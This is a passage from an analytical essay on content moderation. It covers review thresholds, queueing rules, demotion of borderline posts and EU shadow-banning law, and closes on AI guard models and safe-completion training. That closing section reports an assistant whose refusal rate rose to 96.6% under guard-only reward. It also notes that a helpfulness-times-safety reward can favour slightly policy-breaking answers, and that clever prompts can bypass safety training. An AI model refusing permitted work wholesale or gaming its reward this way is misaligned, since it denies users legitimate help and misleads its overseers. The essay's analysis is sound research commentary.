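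Their first objection to a band with two fixed thresholds is that it usually looks only at a post's average expected harm. Two invented types show the problem:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per period | half the posts +0.1, half −0.1 | 10% of posts +8, 90% −3 |
| Average cost | 0 | −1.9 |
| Expected loss from keeping a post | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Expected loss from removing a post | 0.05 | 2.7 |

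A system with thresholds on the average would review type A, which sits on the line between harmful and benign, and would keep type B automatically. But reviewing a type B post saves 0.8 per period, 16 times as much as reviewing a type A post. This objection applies to real platforms, where a beheading and a bloody nose can break the same rule. It doesn't apply when every missed violation carries the same loss M and every false block the same loss F, because p then determines what a review would save.

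Lykouris and Weng also object that fixed thresholds don't adjust to changes in arrivals and staffing. During a surge, so many posts fall within the band that reviewers reach them late. In a quiet period, reviewers have time to spare while the system makes avoidable mistakes on posts just outside the band.

Their rule is BACID, short for Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay. When a post arrives, the system does the following:

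1. It estimates the expected loss per period from keeping a post of this type and from removing it, and takes the cheaper action for now.
2. It multiplies the smaller loss by the number of periods in which people are likely to view the post. The result is the idiosyncrasy loss, which is what an immediate review could save.
3. It counts the posts of the same type that are already waiting. This number stands in for the delay that one more post would impose on later ones.
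4. It sends the post to review if the idiosyncrasy loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, is greater than the count.

When a reviewer is free, the system chooses a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how hard each type is to review.

Suppose posts of both invented types stay in view for ten periods and the weight is 0.5. For type B, the weighted loss is 0.8 × 10 × 0.5 = 4, so the system admits a type B post whenever fewer than four are waiting. For type A, the weighted loss is 0.25, so the system admits a type A post only when none is waiting.

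The length of the queue acts as the shadow price here. As the queue grows, a post needs a larger expected benefit from review to be admitted, and nobody has to forecast the day's volume. The boxer's photograph might therefore go to a reviewer at dawn, when the queue is short, but be decided automatically at noon, when it is longer.

Lykouris and Weng judge a policy by its average regret, which is how much more it loses per period than an idealized benchmark with the same review capacity. They prove that using only the classifier or only reviewers can produce regret that grows at least in proportion to ℓ, the longest time a post stays in view. BACID's regret grows no faster than √(Kℓ), even if arrivals and staffing vary. They also prove that no deterministic policy can guarantee slower growth than √ℓ. If posts stay in view 100 times as long, BACID's bound is therefore ten times as high for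 the same K, while the lower bound for the classifier alone is 100 times as high.

These bounds describe rates of growth, so they do not show which policy is better on a particular platform. They also get weaker as the number of types rises. When K is as large as ℓ, √(Kℓ) equals ℓ, and BACID's guarantee is no better than the growth rate for the classifier alone. In numerical simulations, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion, even when those rules could adapt to changing arrivals and staffing. These results are encouraging, but simulated queues are much simpler than Facebook's.

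### Labels only for the posts people see

Reviewers' decisions also become training data, and posts that skip review never get a label, which researchers call selective sampling. If a classifier gives a new kind of violent footage a score of 0.02, the platform allows every such video, and no reviewer corrects the score unless someone reports one of the videos.

The basic version of BACID takes the distribution of costs for each type as given. A common way to learn an unknown quantity is to estimate it optimistically. Here that means using the highest loss still consistent with the reviews so far, so that unfamiliar types look worth reviewing. Each review then makes the estimate more precise.

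Lykouris and Weng show that optimism alone can be inefficient because it considers only the benefit of reviewing the current post. The label from that review can also correct the automatic decision on every later post of the same type. When the queue is long, an optimistic system may not send a post for review even though its label would have justified the delay.

OLBACID, their learning version, adds a second way for posts to reach review. If the estimate for a type of post is so uncertain that the automatic decision may be wrong, and the possible loss is above a threshold, the post joins a separate queue that gets priority. This queue holds only one post at a time, which limits how much of the reviewers' time it can take. Reserving some reviewers for labelling instead would waste their time during a surge. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning adds a term of order Kℓ/√T to the average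 regret after T periods, so running the system four times as long halves that term.

If types depend on the full content of a post, K can be enormous. COLBACID avoids this by estimating losses from d numerical features that all types share, and by counting waiting posts in G groups with similar review speeds. Its regret is of order √(Gℓ) + ℓ(Δ + d√(G/T)), which does not include K. Here Δ is the largest difference in review speed that the designer allows within a group. Broader groups lower G but raise Δ, and the number of posts waiting is a poor guide to the delay when a group mixes one-line comments with hour-long videos.

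### Reviewers who make mistakes

Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer sees the true cost of every post. Suppose instead that reviewers get a fraction e of posts wrong, and that they do so equally often with violations and with harmless posts. The expected cost of a review is then

r + e[pM + (1 − p)F].

Reviewing is cheaper than allowing the post when this is less than pM. Collecting the terms that contain p gives r + eF < p[(1 − e)M + eF], so the lower edge of the band is

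(r + eF)/[(1 − e)M + eF].

Reviewing is cheaper than blocking when the same cost is less than (1 − p)F. That gives p[(1 − e)F + eM] < (1 − e)F − r, so the upper edge is

[(1 − e)F − r]/[(1 − e)F + eM].

With M at 10, F at 4, r at 1 and an error rate of 10%, the review band runs from about 0.15 (1.4/9.4) to about 0.57 (2.6/4.6).

| Reviewers' error rate | Lower edge | Upper edge | Width of the band |
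|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 32.5% | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

As before, the band closes where allowing and blocking have the same expected cost. At that point a review is worthwhile only if

r < (1 − 2e) × MF/(M + F).

Reviewers who are wrong half the time are not worth using even if they work for nothing.

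Reviewer error weakens the case for reviewing nearly everything once reviews become cheap, as they may with Meta's shift to AI review. At a price of 0.1 per review, the best band runs from 0.01 to 0.975 if reviewers are perfect, but only from 0.05 to 0.76 if they err 10% of the time. Nearly all posts that score below 0.05 are harmless, and wrongly removing a tenth of them would do more harm than catching the few violations would prevent.

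Reviewer errors also reduce the number of posts worth reviewing. If posts are spread evenly across scores, the band for reviewers with a 10% error rate contains about 19,200 posts a day, which the invented platform's staff can just about handle. A manager who assumed that reviewers were always right would think the team was 10,000 reviews a day short and might hire more people, when training the existing ones would do more good. Having three people review each post and vote would not be worthwhile at these prices, because it would cost 3 and even a perfect review is worth at most 2.86.

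A platform cannot measure e directly unless it knows the right answers, but it can see how often reviewers disagree. If two reviewers make independent mistakes, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2e(1 − e). An error rate of 10% produces disagreement on 18% of posts, and 32.5% produces it on about 44%. So if pairs of reviewers disagree on more than 44% of a certain type of post, then at these costs no post of that type is worth reviewing, whatever its score. (Low disagreement is less informative, since reviewers with the same bad training can agree on the wrong answer.)

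Review is therefore least useful for the posts that reviewers disagree about most. The pomegranate video, which scored 0.55, is well worth reviewing because nearly anyone who watches it gets it right. Reviewing it costs 1, compared with an expected cost of 1.8 for blocking it. The boxer's photograph scored 0.34. If reviewers are so divided on such pictures that e is 0.4, reviewing it has an expected cost of about 3.4, compared with 2.64 for removing it automatically. The original band sends both posts to review.

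Calling 40% of the boxer's reviewers mistaken assumes that there is a right decision about his picture. If there isn't, e measures how much the decision depends on who makes it, and another opinion from the same pool of reviewers still does little to settle the case. The framework by Villate-Castillo and colleagues nevertheless sends a comment to a moderator when it predicts that annotators would disagree about it. That makes sense if the moderator has more context or authority than the annotators, or if the platform wants to find out where its rule needs rewriting, but it makes little sense if the moderator is just another annotator.

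### Measured workloads

Public figures for r and e are hard to find. According to Makhijani and colleagues, Facebook has a statistical system called CLARA that estimates how often reviewers make each kind of mistake and uses those estimates to combine several reviewers' verdicts. The formulas need these error rates, preferably for each type of post. The cost of a review also varies widely because a review can take from a few seconds to many minutes.

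According to figures Lykouris and Weng take from Facebook, the company had about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023, or four million posts per reviewer. A reviewer working 160 hours a month would have to check seven posts every second to see them all. At 30 seconds each, without a break, they could check about one in 200.

Even reviewers' working time is hard to measure. Makhijani and colleagues mention treating periods without mouse or keyboard activity as a rough sign of inactivity, but this could count a reviewer who stops to think about a case as idle.

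OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images provides a more direct figure for workload. OpenAI (2026) released it in November with a model card, a document that describes a model's training, performance and limitations. Reviewers use the score the classifier gives each image to decide what to look at first. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome the card's detail on the trade-off between false alarms and missed images, because organizations need it to set thresholds and decide when to involve people.

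Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in OpenAI's early evaluations, the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding roughly as many abusive ones as the company's existing system. A flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags makes each flag 1/0.52, or 1.9, times as likely to be right. A similar improvement would cut the invented platform's queue from 30,000 posts to 15,600. Its staff could review them all, so the shadow price would fall to zero.

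The origin of the 48% figure is unclear. Kumari attributes it to internal evaluations, while The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) attributes it to early testing with partners. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* presents it as the company's estimate of what the classifier would flag. The figure compares the classifier with one existing system, so it doesn't show how many abusive images both missed.

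El Observador reports that when reviewers checked images flagged in production, they confirmed 72% as previously unknown abuse material. This share may be very different at other organizations, because it depends on how common such images are. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abusive images and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. If one image in 300 is abusive, about 73% of the flags are correct. If only one in 3,000 is abusive, 21% of the flags are correct, and reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms.

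Rodriguez and colleagues note that child safety classifiers help protect investigators from the mental health risks of seeing large volumes of traumatic material. The 48% reduction in the review queue may protect them less than it appears to. If the new system finds as many abusive images as the old one, the images that leave the queue are mostly harmless. Reviewers then see about as much abuse as before, and it makes up nearly twice the share of their work. If an employer fills the time saved with more flagged images, each reviewer will see more abuse than under the old system.

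## Demotion as a penalty for content near the line

A platform can demote a post that is awaiting review, leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. Platforms also demote posts that are not awaiting review, because they judge that the posts follow the rules but come too close to breaking them.

### How a ranking system lowers a post's reach

According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model first selects about 500 posts for each user, and Meta applies some of its measures against problematic posts at this stage. Other models then predict how valuable each post will be to that user. The system turns the predictions into a relevance score and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

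Meta doesn't publish the size of its penalties, so suppose that it demotes a post by multiplying its relevance score by a number below 1. The street fight video has a relevance of 80 for some user, and the classifier gives it a 0.6 probability of breaking the rule. With a fixed step, the system might halve the relevance of every post that the classifier scores above 0.5, which takes the video down to 40. With a proportional penalty, it might multiply relevance by 1 minus the classifier's score, which takes the video down to 32. Posts scoring 0.49 and 0.51 get almost the same proportional penalty, but the fixed step halves the relevance of only the second.

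Reach doesn't fall in proportion to relevance, so halving a post's relevance can amount to removal for one post and make little difference to another. If a user stops scrolling at a post with a relevance of 45, she never sees the street fight video, which the penalty cut from 80 to 40, but she would still see a post cut from 95 to 47.5.

Meta's penalty depends on more than a post's content. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* lists the system's confidence in its prediction and the number of times the poster has broken the rules, and adds that Meta may adjust demotions in one region during a critical event. Two people who post the same clip can therefore reach very different audiences.

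### Probable violations and permitted posts

In 2021, Facebook published a list of demotions that put "likely violating" and "borderline" content under the same heading (Neowin, *Here is the type of content Facebook demotes on its platform*), although the reasons for demoting them differ.

When Meta demotes a post as a likely violation, it removes the post if a reviewer confirms the violation, and the reason for the demotion disappears if the reviewer clears it. Platforms use "borderline" for content they already consider within their rules, so no pending decision would end its demotion. The person who posted it gains nothing by arguing that it follows the rules, because the company already agrees.

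A permitted gory image clearly complies with the rule, so it is not a borderline case in the philosophical sense, even if it is very close to the line. The pomegranate video isn't one either, but a system could demote it as a likely violation because it scored 0.55.

Comparing expected losses gives little support for demoting suspected posts permanently. If a missed violation has a loss of 10, a false block has a loss of 4 and a post has a 0.2 probability of breaking the rule, allowing the post has an expected loss of 2 and blocking it 3.2. If harm and lost speech are both proportional to the views gained or lost, halving the post's reach has an expected loss of 2.6, the average of the two. Under that assumption, any level of demotion gives a weighted average of the two losses, so it can't do better than the better of allowing and blocking. Demotion can do better only if harm or lost speech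 isn't proportional to views, for example if a hoax does little harm until it reaches a large audience, or if a speaker cares much more about reaching friends than strangers.

Temporary demotion is easier to justify, because fewer people see a post before it is reviewed. Suppose a post would get half its views before a reviewer reached it. If demotion halves that early traffic and only postpones the lost views, a quarter of the total comes before the review. The review can then affect three quarters of the views instead of half. This cuts the effort per affected view by a third, so more posts are worth reviewing. For footage of a breaking event, though, the postponed views may never come.

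Meta has dropped some of these holding measures. In July 2025, it deleted its guideline *Posts that indicate suspicious virality*, which described limiting posts with unexpectedly high distribution until the poster verified their identity or a review took place. Zuckerberg had already told Congress in August 2024 that Facebook would no longer demote stories awaiting a fact-check, a change that Platformer describes as giving hoaxes a temporary window to spread. Meta made broader cuts to demotions in January 2025, but it still lists likely violations among the content it demotes.

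### Zuckerberg's engagement curve

The best-known argument for demoting permitted posts comes from a note that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, published in November 2018. Facebook emailed the note to officials working on disinformation, and a copy is in the files of the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). Zuckerberg wrote that wherever Facebook drew the line between permitted and banned posts, posts closer to it got more engagement on average, even when people said afterwards that they disliked them. He reported this pattern for revealing photographs and for offensive posts that fell short of hate speech, and thought it might also apply to the groups people joined.

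Zuckerberg argued that banning more content on Facebook would not solve the problem, because posts just inside the new line would then attract the most engagement. He proposed that Facebook instead distribute content less the more sensational it was, so that people would have less reason to make it.

For demotion to work, distribution has to fall faster than engagement rises. Suppose 2% of viewers react to a mild clip of a fight and 6% react to one that is only just allowed. With 100,000 views each, the clips get 2,000 and 6,000 reactions. Facebook would have to cut the second clip to fewer than 33,333 views for it to get fewer reactions than the mild one. Zuckerberg's sloping curve also avoids the new line that a fixed step would create, where a clip just outside the demotion zone would keep all its views and most of its extra engagement.

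His note gives no figures for the rise in engagement, and the evidence is the company's own. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that people engage more with sensational material in general. Engagement would then rise towards any line and keep rising beyond it. That would be a reason to penalize sensational posts, even those nowhere near a rule, but not to penalize posts just for being close to one.

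Facebook said in *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) that it was still working to understand borderline content. It later moved away from demoting such content for everyone. According to Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company removed its general guideline on borderline content in October 2023 because it had adopted personalized ranking. It now makes gory images, profanity and sexually suggestive poses less visible to people who prefer not to see them. Users can also adjust how strongly Meta demotes problematic content in their own feeds.

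Personalization justifies demotion by viewers' tastes, whereas Zuckerberg justified it by creators' incentives. If half the audience is happy to see gory images, a creator who posts them can still do well. Zuckerberg also observed that people click on things they say they dislike, so a system that inferred preferences only from clicks would show them more of those things.

### YouTube's reduction in recommendations

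In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false accounts of 9/11. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of its videos. The affected videos would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

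YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* explains that YouTube trained its models on the consensus of human evaluators, with up to nine opinions on each evaluated video and doctors assessing some medical claims. When Gizmodo asked how YouTube defined "borderline", a spokesperson replied, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies." The evaluators used Google's public guidelines for rating search results, which run to more than 160 pages, so YouTube was demoting videos for nearly breaking its own rules on the basis of a different document.

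In December 2019, YouTube reported that the time non-subscribers in the United States spent watching borderline content through recommendations had dropped by 70% on average. The figure compares 28 days in September and October with January, when the demotions began. It leaves out views that came through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites, so total viewing may have fallen by much less. The comparison also had no control group, so part of the drop may reflect fading interest in particular conspiracy theories rather than the demotions.

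Platformer reported a larger figure for Meta, whose internal analyses found that its classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. Both figures come from the companies that ran the systems, and both measure the effect on the intended targets, not how many harmless videos lost viewers. A platform could measure both effects by exempting a random sample of flagged posts from demotion, having people check that sample, and comparing its reach with that of the rest.

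By March 2021, YouTube had extended the policy to every market where it operated. That October, Business Today (2021) reported that YouTube aimed to bring borderline content below 0.5% of views from recommendations. Whether it meets that goal depends on what evaluators count as borderline and how well the system finds it.

### The speed-limit objection

In *Moderating Borderline Content While Respecting Fundamental Values*, a paper for a Europol conference, Macdonald and Vaughan (2023) object that being close to a limit is not an offence. Driving at 48, 49 or 50 kilometres per hour is fine where the speed limit is 50. A platform that wants to penalize a permitted post therefore needs a reason other than the post's closeness to the line, and they think companies have struggled to give one. YouTube, for example, once described borderline videos as ones that it did not "necessarily want to recommend",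 which does not explain why.

Legal scholars Macdonald and Vaughan attribute part of the problem to the word itself, which covers gory images, suggestive poses, vaccine misinformation and much else. No short definition could be precise and still fit all of these. In a longer journal version of the paper, they propose a closed list of content types, each with its own definition, and an independently supervised procedure for adding new ones. They accept that bad actors can game precise rules more easily, but point out that lawmakers still try to define terrorism despite this risk.

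Macdonald and Vaughan's second demand is that demotion be necessary and proportionate. They argue that burdening speech differs from banning it in degree, as the US Supreme Court has held. This is their answer to defenders of demotion, who often quote the researcher Renée DiResta's slogan that free speech does not mean free reach. They cite the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, which dominated Twitter's unfiltered feed while Facebook's ranked feed was full of people tipping ice water over themselves for charity. The two sites also had different users, so ranking may not explain the whole difference. A platform should therefore name the harm it wants to prevent and check whether something less intrusive would prevent it. FIRE, a US free speech group, argues that labels restrict expression less than demotion does.

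Macdonald and Vaughan's third demand is transparency. They want platforms to tell users when their posts are demoted, give reasons and normally allow an appeal. Companies' public reports mostly count posts that break the rules, so outsiders can't tell how many permitted posts a platform demotes, or what kinds.

### Graded harm and graded penalties

The speed-limit analogy can also support demotion. A car at 49 is almost as dangerous as one at 51, but the law treats them differently because a sharp limit is easy to follow and enforce. Software can adjust a penalty by small amounts, so a platform doesn't have to recommend a post showing one wound to millions of people and ban a post showing a slightly deeper one. Macdonald and Vaughan themselves draw on the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who favours proportionality, the weighing of competing interests, over sorting posts into categories. They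 count it as an advantage that proportionality encourages options between removing a post and leaving it alone.

The platform also takes an action when it recommends a post. Nobody has to help a driver travel just under the speed limit, but a feed has to rank some posts above others, so following the rules can't entitle every post to a place near the top.

The reply works best for gory images, since a more severe wound is plausibly more distressing. It works badly for a video that claims the earth is flat, which is not a milder version of some forbidden video. If a phony cure could kill people, it may do more harm than many posts the platform removes, and the sensible response would be to change the rule.

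A graded penalty also needs a measure of harm, but a classifier's score measures only how likely a post is to break the rule. If the penalty were proportional to the score, the pomegranate video at 0.55 would lose more reach than the boxer's photograph at 0.34, although nobody is hurt in the video. To match the penalty to the harm, a platform would need a separate model trained on people's judgments of severity.

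Even a proportionate penalty must be clear to the person it affects. A driver can see the speed limit and her own speed, but the boxer can't see how close Meta judges his photograph to be to the line or how much reach it has lost. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* draws the same contrast between demotion and removal, which the affected user can at least observe.

Heldt (2020), in *Borderline speech*, interviewed 11 Instagram users whose pictures the platform had removed. Only one of the nine whose pictures were removed under its nudity ban found the removal understandable. Afterwards they became more cautious, for instance blurring parts of their pictures or posting fewer nudes. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and these users knew their pictures had been removed. People who notice only that their audience has shrunk may change the wrong thing, or give up a subject that had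 nothing to do with the drop.

### Reasons for demotion under Article 17

European Union law requires platforms to explain many demotions. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, entitles affected users to a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for restrictions on a post's visibility, including demotion.

The duty to give reasons applies when the platform acts because it considers the post illegal or "incompatible with their terms and conditions". That fits the demotion of likely violations fairly well, but it fits borderline content less well because the platform agrees that such content follows the rules. A court might treat published demotion guidelines as part of the terms, and the duty would then cover both. Otherwise a platform would have to explain a demotion to someone whose post it suspects of breaking the rules, but not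 to someone whose post it has found to follow them.

The first case on shadow banning, which means restricting a user's visibility without telling them, concerned a suspected violation. In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch privacy expert, shared a news item on X (formerly Twitter) about criticism of EU plans to combat child sexual abuse material. His account then became hard for others to find. According to DSA Observatory's *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, X's lawyers confirmed in January 2024 that his posts had triggered the restriction and that X had lifted it after an internal review. X had wrongly linked his post to child sexual exploitation.

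Mekić represented himself in the Amsterdam District Court, where his claims included an estimated $1.87 for the loss of his paid service. X argued that Article 17 did not apply because the restriction covered his whole account, not just one post. The court disagreed and held that X owed him a statement of reasons.

Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that such a duty forces sites to explain themselves to trolls, and effectively outlaws a tactic that works only if its target doesn't know about it. The objection has some force for spammers, who can use each explanation to improve their next attempt, but less in a case like Mekić's. X's classifier had mistaken a discussion of abuse material for the material itself, and X hadn't told Mekić, the person best placed to correct the mistake.

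## Middle labels and partial answers in AI assistants

An AI assistant has to reply within seconds, usually before anyone could review the exchange, so software has to handle borderline cases. The assistant also can't demote a doubtful request the way a platform can demote a post in a feed.

### Guard models and their two labels

Training can teach an assistant to refuse harmful requests, but many companies also run a guard model alongside it, usually a much smaller one. The guard checks the user's request before it reaches the assistant, the assistant's answer before it reaches the user, or both. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using a separate model. Safety training can be so superficial that a cleverly worded prompt gets past it, and retraining a large assistant whenever a policy changes is slow and expensive.

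Most guards return only "safe" or "unsafe". Two labels suit the surrounding software, which can either pass a message on or stop it. They also match the available data, since some standard collections of labelled prompts have no third label.

An operator with access to a guard's scores could still build an abstention band from them. But some guards, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, do not give customers an explicit score. Guards built on open language models produce a probability for each label, but Kang and colleagues found no clear evidence that these probabilities are calibrated.

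A "safe" label may also mean only that the guard's policy doesn't cover the topic. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards on rules from eight domains. Azure Content Safety flagged 13% of the harmful examples from messaging platforms and none of those from finance.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a third label, "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines it as content whose harmfulness may depend on context or may be judged differently across applications.

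That definition combines two kinds of case. The message about Dan getting slaughtered is an example of request ambiguity because it depends on context. A description of a stabbing might be acceptable on a crime-fiction site and unacceptable in a homework helper for children. Each site's rule can be clear about the description, so it need not be a borderline case of either. The definition does not mention policy vagueness, where a single rule leaves a case unsettled.

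The Qwen team had more than 1.19 million training examples, but few that it could label controversial. It had noticed that changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples in training moved some borderline cases from one label to the other, and it used this effect to find more of them:

1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half, it trained two models with different mixes of examples, one tuned to be strict and the other loose.
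3. Both models labelled the second half. Where they agreed, the example kept the shared label. Where they conflicted, it became "controversial".
4. The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

The models labelled only examples they had not trained on, which reduces the risk that they repeat memorised labels. The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct labelling errors.

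The method resembles that of Charoenphakdee and colleagues, which abstains when two classifiers disagree. The Qwen team used the disagreements as training labels, so the finished guard can return "controversial" by itself. In both methods, the size of the middle group depends on how differently the designers set the two models.

These steps don't test whether a case depends on context or whether applications would disagree about it. Suppose someone asks how to kill a zombie process, a programmer's term for a finished program that the computer has not yet removed from its process list. If the strict model flags the question because of the word "kill" and the loose one doesn't, the question is labeled "controversial", although anyone who knows the term can see that it is harmless. The conflict would then reflect classifier uncertainty. Whether such conflicts can ever indicate vagueness is a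 separate question.

### One guard scored against two policies

Operators can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial cases as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats them as safe. The table gives the F1 scores of the 8-billion-parameter version on seven sets of English prompts. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision with recall, so it is low if a guard raises many false alarms or misses many harmful prompts.

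| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

Both columns use the same guard labels and differ only in how the middle label is counted. Counting controversial prompts as unsafe raises the score on Aegis by about 15 points and lowers it on ToxicChat by about 14. The labels in Aegis evidently follow a stricter standard than those in ToxicChat. Scores on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests hardly differ between the two modes, presumably because few of their prompts are borderline.

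A guard model with two labels has to use the same boundary between safe and unsafe on every benchmark. When the Qwen team trained a smaller version without the third label, its F1 scores were 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis, both between those of the strict and loose modes of the same-sized model with the label. A low F1 score may therefore mean that a guard is bad at recognising harm, or that it correctly applies a different policy from the benchmark's.

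This also affects the headline comparison. The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for the 8B model, ahead of 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best earlier guard, but it used the better mode on each benchmark. In a single mode, the model averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below PolyGuard. The team's choice is defensible for an operator who knows which policy it wants, but it counts the better of two Qwen3Guard scores on each benchmark when rivals have only one score each.

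This model's two modes differ by at most about six points on benchmarks of assistants' answers. The Qwen team's explanation is that some benchmark designers let borderline prompts through and trust the assistant to answer safely, while others want to block them before the assistant answers. If that is right, part of the dispute about borderline prompts is about how the assistant will respond to them.

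### Answers between refusing and complying

OpenAI drew a similar conclusion when it changed how it trains its assistants. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model either to comply or to refuse relies too heavily on the model's guess about the user's intent. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained that way, two prompts asking for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt written in a dry tone and refused the other, which opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance."

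The intent behind such a question is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the work, suggests the user might be preparing a July 4 display, doing a school project or building explosives. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the specifics but referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

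The first stage of training teaches the model to choose between three responses: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives only high-level guidance, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, one grader scores each answer for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product, h × s. An answer can earn a high h without doing what the user asked if it offers useful alternatives. With invented scores, four answers to the fireworks question might compare like this:

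| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness while keeping strictly to the policy. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores doesn't quite do that, because the last answer breaks the policy slightly and still earns the highest reward. The result therefore depends on how much the safety grader takes off for small violations.

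OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old version, the decision depended on whether the user was seeking instructions. It now depends on whether the answer would give "meaningful facilitation" by materially lowering the barrier to harm. Requests near the limit are "allowed (with restrictions)", so a user who asks how car thieves work may get a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user says they want to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

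A partial answer lets the assistant respond to an ambiguous request without resolving the ambiguity, because the answer would be acceptable under either reading. However, honest users who need the details, such as a licensed pyrotechnician, don't get them. The policy is also still vague, because "meaningful" and "high-level" have borderline cases of their own. The classifier now has to judge how much detail is too much instead of judging the user's purpose.

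### How well safe completions work

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Reviewers without access to OpenAI's policy compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

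Automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave similar results, with the clearest safety gain on prompts of unclear intent. Safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale, but part of that gain comes from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal gets 1 point and a reply with safety education gets 2, so a model that adds an explanation to its refusals scores higher even if the user didn't want the explanation.

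The comparison of GPT-5 with o3 showed larger gains but is harder to interpret, because the two models differ in many ways besides safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages measure how severe the unsafe answers were, not how common they were. OpenAI has since retired both models from ChatGPT, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and the results are weak evidence about how often its current models refuse harmless borderline requests.

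The Qwen team encountered over-refusal, the refusal of requests that an assistant should answer, when it trained a small assistant with Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the only reward. WildGuard, a different guard model, classified all of the assistant's answers as safe, but the assistant's refusal rate had risen from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second reward scheme penalized unsafe answers heavily and refusals about half as much, and otherwise rewarded helpfulness. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still classified 98.1% of answers as safe. A large Qwen model classified only 86.5% as safe, so some of the partial answers may be borderline.

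*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more modest approach, steering a model towards explaining its refusals and suggesting constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. The steered model would still refuse the pyrotechnician wherever the original did, but its refusals would be more useful.

### Clarifying questions

An assistant can also ask what the user means. OpenAI covers this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) advised the assistant to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" when it might misunderstand a task. Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it.

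OpenAI changed its refusal style for harmful requests to safe completion in September 2025. In the October version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to follow instructions except in categories that "require refusal or safe completion". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including harm minimization and human agency. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the revision also changed some default behaviours and dropped most of the detailed style guidance.

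It makes sense to treat the two situations differently because the owner of the desktop wants the assistant to understand him, so his answer is informative. Someone who wants to build a bomb will say that he is planning a fireworks display. If 1% of the people who ask about fireworks are malicious, and everyone gives an innocent explanation, then 1% of those who give the explanation are still malicious, so their answers don't help the assistant identify them.

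Asking the user a question can still help when the answer is hard to fake or the user has no reason to lie. For example, a moderator of the chess club's group could paste in the thread about Dan. But no reply settles how much detail counts as "meaningful facilitation", because the policy leaves that unclear.

### Passing doubtful prompts to a larger model

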